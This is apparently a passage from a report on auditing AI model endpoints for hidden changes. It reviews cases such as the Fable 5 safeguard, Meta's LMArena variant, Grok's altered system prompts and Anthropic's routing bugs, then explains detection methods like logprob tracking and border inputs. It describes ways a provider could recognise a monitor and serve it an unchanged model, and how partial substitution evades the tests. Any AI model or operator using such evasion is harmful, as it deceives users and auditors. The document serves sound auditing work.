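A hidden change also casts doubt on many requests it does not affect. Mowshowitz accepts that, judged only by the answers people received, the hidden version was the gentlest way to meet Anthropic's requirements, but he still calls it a serious mistake. He argues that putting 3% of queries and 10% or 50% of organisations under suspicion does more harm than visibly downgrading 0.3% of requests. His figures are illustrative, but people did react this way. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking friends in AI safety research whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Almost none could tell, and they were reluctant to use the model at all. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust Fable 5 in his own field. After the reversal, he praised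 how quickly it came but thought it had not fully restored trust.

The critics have the better argument here. When a visible safeguard is triggered by mistake, the user loses one answer from the stronger model. A hidden safeguard affects how users interpret every disappointing answer, including the great majority it did not change. Users also cannot rely much on their own impressions, as a comment under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* shows. The commenter, writing after the reversal, had asked Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint and received a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over. The work was good enough that the commenter would not have detected the switch without the notice.

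Mowshowitz also partly defends Anthropic, noting that every AI company holds its models back on some subjects in ways users cannot see, usually through training. But training changes the model for everyone, so anyone testing the public model also tests the effects of that training. A safeguard that switches on only for selected requests may not affect the results of a public test.

### Whether anyone measured it

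No outsider appears to have published a measurement of the silent safeguard. The available information about its methods, targets and reach comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz mentions many confident claims on social media that the true rate must have been much higher than 0.03%, but cites no data to support them.

Fable 5's original system card disclosed the silent safeguard and specified that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* contradicts it on both points, reporting that researchers found that Fable 5 was quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose this. The report may have confused the silent safeguard with the visible ones, and it is weak evidence that anyone detected the silent one independently.

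Testers also had very little time. Anthropic announced the reversal within about two days. Then, on 12 June, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the model's return to 1 July, by which time the hidden version of the safeguard was gone. To measure it, a tester would have had to collect answers to LLM-development tasks in the first few days and compare them with answers from the same model without the safeguard. Mythos 5 has the same weights and would have been a nearly ideal reference, but only vetted partners could use it.

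Outsiders did measure the visible safeguards, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects the results. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. Vals AI, another testing firm, scored the model twice on a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

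Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded even these announced switches in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to establish which model had done what. The hidden safeguard did not switch models, so the log had no switch to record.

Anthropic's own results show that an average score can easily conceal a safeguard. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had taken over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, but the score fell by less than 4 points because Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% on its own. The difference was even smaller on SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, which does not trigger the safeguard. The two versions scored 80.3% and 80%. A tester comparing scores like these would have been very unlikely to find a change aimed at a few kinds of LLM research.

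### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high rank on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The model Meta had submitted to the site was a different variant, labelled "Experimental", which briefly ranked second overall (Ferrara, 2026, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*).

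This substitution helped Meta's reputation and misled people who chose the public model because of its rank. Meta's launch material did mention an experimental chat version, so the variant was not completely secret. Users noticed that the model on LMArena wrote longer answers, full of emojis, while the downloadable one did not. They could compare the two because the weights were public.

LMArena confirmed the discrepancy within days and said that Meta's interpretation of its submission policy did not match what it expected from providers. It released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and tightened its rules. It later ranked the public version around 32nd. The gap between the two versions' rankings is the closest any of these cases comes to a measured effect, but it reflects voters' preferences, and a chattier style can win votes without making a model more capable.

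Ferrara classes the incident as a "defeat device", by analogy with the Volkswagen software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. The definition requires something that tells a test from ordinary use, a concealed change in behaviour, and a better result on the test. The analogy is useful but slightly too strong, because Volkswagen's software had to recognise a test, whereas Meta submitted a different model under a slightly different name.

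The Fable 5 safeguard fits the definition less well. Anthropic had declared the trigger in its system card, though it did not tell users when a request met it. The safeguard was meant to weaken certain answers in ordinary use, not to improve a test score. An auditor who looks only for unusually high test scores would miss such a safeguard.

### Grok's system prompts

Several cases from 2025 involve changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, users who asked Grok about its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real, blamed an employee who had added it without approval, and said the company had removed it. His confirmation mattered because a model can invent a system prompt when a user asks for one.

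In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on X about unrelated subjects. The instruction behind these replies applied to everyone who used Grok on X, and it was so clumsy that ordinary users noticed the change within hours, without having to extract the prompt. xAI announced the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early on 14 May. It promised stricter internal review and began to publish Grok's system prompts.

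Publishing the prompts did not prevent a worse incident in July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI attributed the posts to an update in the code that feeds the model. It said the update was active for 16 hours and restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, but that the underlying model had not changed. Users could tell from Grok's posts that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the weights, the prompt or the surrounding code.

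### Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025

The best-documented accidental case comes from Anthropic. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had worsened, and some suspected that the company was degrading the model to save money. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load and attributed the problem to three overlapping bugs.

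The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Around 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

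The other two bugs affected how the servers chose tokens. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of an English answer. The other came from a fault in the compiler for Google's AI chips, which sometimes made the software drop the most likely token.

Anthropic could not separate these causes from user complaints alone. The bugs affected different models on different hardware at different rates, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. One customer could therefore get bad responses repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules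 also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

The users were right that quality had dropped, but if the postmortem is accurate, some wrongly believed that Anthropic had lowered it deliberately. They could not have discovered this mistake from the model's answers, which is a reason for caution when inferring a motive from a result. Similar complaints have continued, and Goldman mentions another wave in early 2026, after Anthropic made unannounced changes to Claude Code that developers blamed for worse performance.

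### Routing in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Later that month, people who had chosen the older GPT-4o began to complain that some of their answers came from a different model. Many of them valued GPT-4o for its conversational style, which probably made them quick to notice the difference.

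Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed the routing. It applied to individual messages, so one reply could come from a different model and the next from GPT-4o again. ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. OpenAI had disclosed the policy in advance, but the interface did not show each switch as it happened. Users who missed the announcement would not have known that the model could change, much like Fable 5 users who had not read the system card.

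### How the cases were discovered

| Case | First public sign | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 safeguard | A passage in the system card | Anthropic's own text and its reversal |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Users compared the ranked and public models | LMArena's statement and later ranking |
| Grok, February 2025 | Users got the model to reveal an instruction | Confirmation by an xAI co-founder |
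| Grok, May and July 2025 | Strange or offensive posts | xAI's explanations |
| Claude bugs, 2025 | Complaints about quality | Anthropic's investigation |
| ChatGPT routing | Complaints about tone, after an announcement | OpenAI's confirmation |

Outsiders could usually tell that something had changed but had trouble establishing what. The decisive evidence came from the provider in every case except Llama 4 Maverick. Llama was different because its weights were public and an independent organisation held the model's answers and the votes on them.

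None of these discoveries began with a statistical test, although monitoring studies have since found unannounced changes on other endpoints. The known cases are a biased sample. People found the Grok instructions because they were crude, the Claude bugs because they affected so many users, and the Fable 5 safeguard because Anthropic wrote about it. A subtle change for a few accounts, made by a provider that kept quiet, would have produced none of these signs, so the short list of known cases is poor evidence that such changes are rare.

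According to Ferrara, Volkswagen's software came to light when researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from cars on the road, where the software did not detect a test, and found far more pollution than in the laboratory. That comparison led to the regulator's case against the company.

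## Watching one endpoint for changes over time

A monitor compares an endpoint with its own earlier record to check whether it still behaves the same way.

An endpoint's name is a poor guide to whether the model behind it has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight of the nine keep a public changelog, but these cover launches and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. An auditor should therefore monitor a dated name where there is one. Reading the contract first is also worthwhile, because six of the nine either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to cover it.

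### Setting up a monitor

The auditor first records a baseline by choosing a few short prompts, fixing every setting the API allows, sending each prompt many times, and storing the answers with timestamps and any version name the API returns. Because numerical noise may vary with server traffic, the baseline should include busy and quiet hours, ideally over a full week.

The monitor then sends the same prompts on a schedule and compares the new answers with the baseline. If the difference passes a threshold the auditor set beforehand, the auditor collects fresh samples and runs the test again. Reusing the original samples can't confirm a change, because if they differed from the baseline by chance, they would show the same difference again.

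*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, called Stability Monitor. Each check sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, and measures how far the new set is from the baseline. A permutation test turns that distance into a p-value, and the system adds up the evidence over successive checks. After an alarm, the latest set becomes the new baseline, so a single change doesn't keep setting off alarms.

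The team tried it on models they hosted themselves. The first check after each change detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. In November 2025, the team monitored commercial endpoints for the open-weight model Kimi K2. The system found no changes at Moonshot, which made the model, but nearly every check of the host DeepInfra raised an alarm. Leshin and colleagues caution that a host may send requests to a mixture of machines, which makes it hard to tell repeated changes from constant instability. In December, the host Parasail confirmed that one alarm was caused by its move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, though the weights may not have changed.

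An auditor can also compare each batch of answers with the previous batch instead of a fixed baseline. This raises fewer false alarms when answers drift slowly and harmlessly, but it can miss a gradual rollout. If a provider moves 2% of requests to a new model each day, answers from consecutive days look almost identical, even though after a month they differ substantially from the original baseline.

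### Tracking log probabilities

If an endpoint returns logprobs, the auditor can use a much cheaper test. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token, which the API returns with the logprobs of the most likely candidates. The prompt doesn't need to target a particular change, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts the probabilities in almost every answer.

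The test compares two sets of samples, for example ten from last month and ten from today. A token near the bottom of the list may be missing from some samples, in which case the method gives it the lowest logprob in that sample, since its true value can't be higher. It then averages each token's logprob within each set. If token i has an average of a_i in the first set and b_i in the second, and n different tokens appear in total, the test statistic is:

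S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

The three-token model from the first section has logits of 2, 1 and 0 and logprobs of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. If a change raises the second logit by 0.1, the logprobs become −0.43, −1.33 and −2.43. The first and third logprobs fall because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The differences are about 0.025, 0.075 and 0.025, so S is 0.042.

Whether 0.042 is large depends on the endpoint's normal noise. A permutation test accounts for this by repeatedly shuffling the 20 samples into two groups of ten and recalculating S. Many shuffles will reach 0.042 by chance if each logprob normally varies by about 0.1 between identical requests, but almost none will if it varies by about 0.01.

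### How small a change the test can detect

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that generates 58 altered variants of a model. They fine-tuned some variants for 1 to 512 steps, using one example per step and either full fine-tuning or LoRA. They made the others by removing some of the weights or adding random noise. They trained on ordinary chatbot conversations so that the changes would be realistic and hard to spot. Applying the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave 290 variants.

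Each method's score is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a test of an altered model gives a larger statistic than a test of an unaltered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. One rival method tracks a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the wording of longer answers.

| Method | AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
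|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

Logprob tracking scored higher on accuracy than the algebra questions, but its lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944). The difference in cost is clear, although the $0.14 figure is slightly misleading because it covers only one request an hour at the GPT-4.1 prices the paper uses, so collecting ten samples takes ten hours. Sending all ten every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

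LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with all three methods. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far training moved the smallest model's weights. LoRA moved them about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning after one step, and about 250 times less after 256 steps. They attribute this to a low-rank adapter being able to reproduce only part of a full update. The training was also very light, with a learning rate far below what is usual for LoRA. An adapter that noticeably changes a commercial model's behaviour would probably move the logprobs more than these did, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

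### Changes on 189 commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They did not know when real changes had happened, so they used a strict detection rule. Each hour, they calculated S between the latest 24 samples and the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

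| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Total time monitored (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
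| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

This rule is much less sensitive than the laboratory test. When S is 1.0, the average token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.042 in the example above would not count, however many samples confirmed it. The 37 shifts are therefore all large, and the monitor may have missed many smaller ones.

Some of the 37 may also be less important than they look. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Two of the changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid versions of the same models.

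A zero in the table is stronger evidence for some providers than for others. At the average rate for all providers, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes, so finding none is good evidence that they had fewer large shifts than most. Hyperbolic's would have had about 1.5 at the same rate, and there would still be about a one in five chance of finding none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints in the sample belonged to companies that host such models.

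The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The monitor could date these shifts to within a day or so, but none of these providers explained what caused them.

### Border inputs

Where an endpoint doesn't return logprobs, the auditor has to use the text of the answers.

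*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make single-token answers much more informative. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or very nearly tied, as the most likely first token. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one token then appears much more often than the others.

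Suppose tokens A and B are exactly tied. Each has a probability of 50% at any temperature. A change to the model then raises A's logit by δ. With only two tokens, the softmax formula reduces to:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ / T))

If δ is 0.02, A's probability at temperature 1 rises only to 50.5%, and an auditor would need more than 150,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At temperature 0.01, the same δ makes δ/T equal to 2, so A's probability rises to 88% and about 20 answers from each side are enough.

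Low temperature helps only if the tokens are tied. If A starts with a lead of 0.1, its probability at temperature 0.01 is already above 99.99%, and a further 0.02 makes no visible difference. The theory in the paper expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio. For two tokens and a small shift δ, the squared ratio for each answer is:

SNR² = p(1 − p) δ² / T²

Here p is A's probability before the change. As the temperature falls, T² shrinks. If there is a tie, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero.

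Exact ties should be almost impossible, since logits can take so many values. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they see to rounding and to the numerical noise that makes identical requests return different results even at temperature 0. This noise interferes with other tests, but it helps an auditor find border inputs because it makes the answer flip between the tied tokens.

### Running the test

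The method, B3IT (black-box border input tracking), first tries up to several thousand one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0. Any prompt that gives more than one answer is a border input. If two tokens each have a 50% chance, two tries would reveal the tie 50% of the time and three tries 75% of the time. The paper shows that three tries per prompt finds border inputs with the fewest requests, unless more than three quarters of the prompts are border inputs. The auditor then picks five border inputs and sends each one 50 times to record a baseline.

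Each later check sends the five prompts three times each, for 15 requests. In the simplest version of the test, the auditor reports a change if any token appears in one set of answers but not the other. With so few samples, this would raise far too many false alarms. Three draws from an unchanged prompt with a 50/50 split between two tokens all give the same token a quarter of the time, so at least one of five such prompts would raise a false alarm in about 76% of checks.

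In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a graded measure, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new share of the answers. If an input used to give A and B equally often and now always gives A, the distance is 0.5. They averaged the distance over the five prompts.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. For the hardest fine-tuning variants, with a single training step, its AUC was 0.87. Model Equality Testing scored 0.61 at about the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. It did much better than in the first paper, partly because the team now also tried it at temperature 0. The models and variants differ as well, but the first comparison probably understated how well Model Equality Testing can perform.

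### What B3IT found in the field

Border inputs were common. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 low-cost endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 76% of them after trying 2,000 prompts. Counting models that answer only after some visible reasoning raised this to 78%. The method could not work on two endpoints on Amazon's cloud service because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it produced.

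In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, they had found border inputs on 53 and checked these daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. The host Together AI had announced one of these changes in its changelog. On 29 January 2026, it began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that a customer who hadn't read the announcement would have had a different model under the old name. The other seven changes have no confirmed explanation, though two involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had also replaced that month.

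A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to work for a different model, so the auditor has to search again after a change. The search costs less than half a cent for an average endpoint in the study. Stability Monitor avoids repeating the search by using the same prompts for every model, but it sends 800 requests per check instead of 15.

The auditor should also keep the temperature exactly the same. Chauvin reports that many endpoints behave differently at temperature 0 than at temperatures just above it, for reasons the team couldn't explain. Switching between the two could look like a change in the model.

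B3IT's main practical weakness is that it needs a low temperature, which newer closed models often don't allow. OpenRouter warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so a monitor that requests temperature 0 could receive ordinary random answers without an error message. At temperature 1, border inputs lose nearly all their advantage, as the 50.5% in the example shows. For such models, an auditor has to use larger samples of text instead, which costs more and misses smaller changes.

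### The cost of testing again and again

An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 5% false-alarm rate will give about 438 false alarms on an endpoint that never changes. For 189 such endpoints, that comes to nearly 83,000.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. To expect only one false alarm per endpoint per year, the auditor would have to ignore any p-value above 1 in 8,760, or about 0.01%. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't measure a p-value that small, so the auditor would need tens of thousands. A stricter threshold also makes real changes harder or slower to detect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay.

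Confirming each alarm with fresh samples is often easier. If the auditor retests after every alarm at the 5% level and requires both tests to show a change, the 438 false alarms fall to about 22. A third test reduces them to about one. These figures assume that the noise in each test is independent. If a busy afternoon caused the first alarm, a retest ten minutes later could easily repeat it, so the auditor should wait or test at a different time of day. Each extra test also makes the auditor more likely to miss a real change. A test with 80% power detects a change twice in a row only 64% of the time.

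A monitor that runs indefinitely works better if it keeps a running score of the evidence. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes how to do this with a likelihood ratio. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by the probability of that answer if the model has changed, divided by its probability if it hasn't. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often the auditor checks the score.

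With the border input above, the answer A has a probability of 88% after the change and 50% before it, so each A multiplies the score by 1.76 and each B multiplies it by 0.24. Six As in a row bring the score to about 30, enough for an alarm. But a long period without a change drives the score towards zero, and after 100 answers from the unchanged model, detecting a change would take more than 100 further answers. The paper therefore also combines scores that start at different times. The 5% guarantee holds only if the auditor knows the old probabilities, and a baseline of 50 answers gives just a rough estimate of them.

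*Who Drifted* (2026) compares alarm rules for pipelines in which one AI model grades another's answers. A common rule that repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent data raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A method that accumulates evidence in the way just described raised one on about 3% and still caught 83% to 100% of the real changes. A third rule, tuned on past data, also raised few false alarms but caught the subtlest change in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other.

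### What a neutral prompt misses

Sending the letter "x" as a prompt can reveal changes that affect every request, such as new weights, a hidden instruction for all users, or quantization across the whole service. It can even reveal fine-tuning on a single topic if the provider serves the fine-tuned weights to everyone, because training on one topic usually shifts answers on others a little.

Monitoring one endpoint with a fixed prompt can't reveal a change that switches on only for certain other topics or accounts. If a provider loads an adapter only when somebody asks about databases, the request "x" always goes to the original model. The monitor is then no more likely to report a change than to raise a false alarm, however many samples it takes. The original Claude Fable 5 safeguard applied to requests about developing language models, so a monitor sending "x" every minute would not have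 detected it. A monitor would also miss a change applied only to other customers' accounts. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, note that companies reselling access to models may route requests according to the prompt, the customer's service tier or the load on the system. An auditor looking for such changes has to use prompts and accounts that could trigger them.

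The two methods that read only the first token can also miss changes that begin later. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without affecting how answers begin. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare because most modifications should affect the first token too. That is reasonable for new weights, but activation steering and some adapters can switch on partway through an answer.

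A provider can also recognise the monitor, because hourly requests for a single token in reply to "x" don't resemble ordinary use. It could then send those requests to an unchanged copy of the model or return stored logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if discovered. Providers can also obstruct the method unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which made each check on OpenRouter more expensive.

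Changes that depend on server load are easier to catch, but only if the auditor samples at the right times. If a provider uses lower precision every afternoon, a monitor that runs once each morning will miss it. Hourly checks will capture the change, but comparing daily averages can still hide it because every day includes the same afternoon dip. The auditor should instead compare afternoon samples with morning ones over several days to separate a regular switch from ordinary noise.

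## Checking an endpoint against the model it claims to serve

Detecting a substitute that was there from the first day requires trusted answers from the advertised model, because comparing an endpoint with its own past can't reveal it. The source of those answers determines which tests are possible.

### Choosing a reference

Running open weights locally gives the auditor the most information. The auditor can generate as many answers as the hardware allows, and can also compute the probability that the local copy assigns to each token in the endpoint's answers. The copy has to run the way hosts normally run the model, with the same chat template, sampling settings and numerical precision. Otherwise the test may detect a difference that substitution didn't cause.

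For a closed model sold by a reseller, the developer's API can serve as the reference. That API often returns only text, and the auditor has to pay for every answer. A match is evidence that the reseller passes on what the developer was serving to the auditor's account at the time. If the developer changes the model for everybody, an honest reseller's endpoint changes with it, and the comparison won't detect the change.

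For a closed model bought directly from its developer, no independent reference exists, and none of the tests below solves this problem.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test that needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the reference and the endpoint and collects several answers to each. A function called a kernel, k, scores how similar two answers are. If both sets come from the same model, an endpoint answer should resemble a reference answer as closely as two reference answers resemble each other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures any shortfall. In its squared form:

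D² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two reference answers, y and y′ are two endpoint answers, and E is the average over all such pairs.

The simplest kernel is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 if they aren't. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time and the endpoint does so 50% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The squared distance is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. The squared differences in each answer's share add up to the same number, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A permutation test then shows how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

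Two long answers almost never match exactly, so this kernel is of little use for them. Gao and colleagues got better results by counting the positions where two answers have the same token or character. For example, "The cat sat" and "The cat ran" match at 9 of 11 characters.

The test was tried on five open-weight models, with 25 Wikipedia snippets as prompts and 10 answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. It detected quantized versions and versions with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in word choice) with a median power of 77.4%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts still came from Wikipedia.

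Those figures come from comparing tokens. Many APIs return only text, so the test must compare characters instead, which makes changes harder to detect. Comparing characters, the test detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B every time, but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time. It detected every swap to a model from another family and 75% of swaps to the larger Llama-3.1 70B.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models at nine hosts. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven of the 31 failed, and no audit cost more than $1. Perplexity failed on all four models, and the answers from its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The team disclosed that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, a host that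 passed every test.

The test rarely detected a change to 8-bit precision, so some of the 20 endpoints that passed may still have been using it. Failing the test doesn't mean that an endpoint's answers were worse. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

### Partial substitution

A provider can save money with less risk of detection by replacing the model for only some requests. Suppose the endpoint in the yes-or-no example sends 20% of requests to the substitute. It then answers "yes" 66% of the time, and the squared distance is 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.0032, which is 1/25 of what it would be if every request went to the substitute.

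The same rule holds for any prompts and any kernel. If a provider replaces a share ρ of requests at random, the squared distance is:

D²(ρ) = ρ² D²(1)

Here D²(1) is the squared distance when the provider replaces every request. The number of answers the auditor needs grows roughly as 1/ρ². In the example, the auditor needs about 90 answers from each side to detect full substitution with 80% power, and about 2,100 from each side to detect 20% substitution.

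Cai and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, mixing answers from the original weights with answers from an 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, it usually missed the 8-bit version even when that version answered every request.

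### Simpler checks

Cai and colleagues also tried several obvious checks, including training a classifier to recognise a model from its style. Earlier work had found that such classifiers can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same series with about 80%. The team trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish four original models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about what guessing would give.

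Benchmark scores did little better. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% with 8-bit weights. The 8-bit version scored higher on a set of graduate-level science questions, at 33.2% against 29.6%. Llama-3 8B lost about 5 points on a mathematics test, but a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature could blame such a drop on the sampling settings.

An auditor cannot expect an endpoint to reproduce a local copy's answers word for word. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts with greedy decoding, and no answer exactly matched the one they had generated locally. Rounding and differences in serving software can cause these mismatches even when the host is serving the model it claims to serve.

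Comparing the endpoint's logprobs with those from a local copy of the model is much more sensitive. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check when the endpoint returns logprobs. Many endpoints don't return them, and the tests that follow are for those endpoints.

### Ranking each answer against local ones

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a local copy of the model to get more information from each API call. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and generates 100 answers with the local copy.

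The local copy then scores every answer. For each token in an answer, it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely and records the token's rank. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer in which every token is the most likely one scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and less predictable answers score higher.

Next, the auditor finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If 37 of them have lower scores, its rank is 0.37, with ties broken at random. When the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so the ranks for all the prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

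ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r_i is the i-th smallest rank. With four prompts, ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, because the endpoint's answers are consistently less predictable than the local copy's.

Zhu and colleagues compared the test with Model Equality Testing, using 100 API calls for each. They varied the share of substituted requests from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. False alarms alone would produce an average of about 0.05.

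| Change | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden prompts that remove safety limits | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

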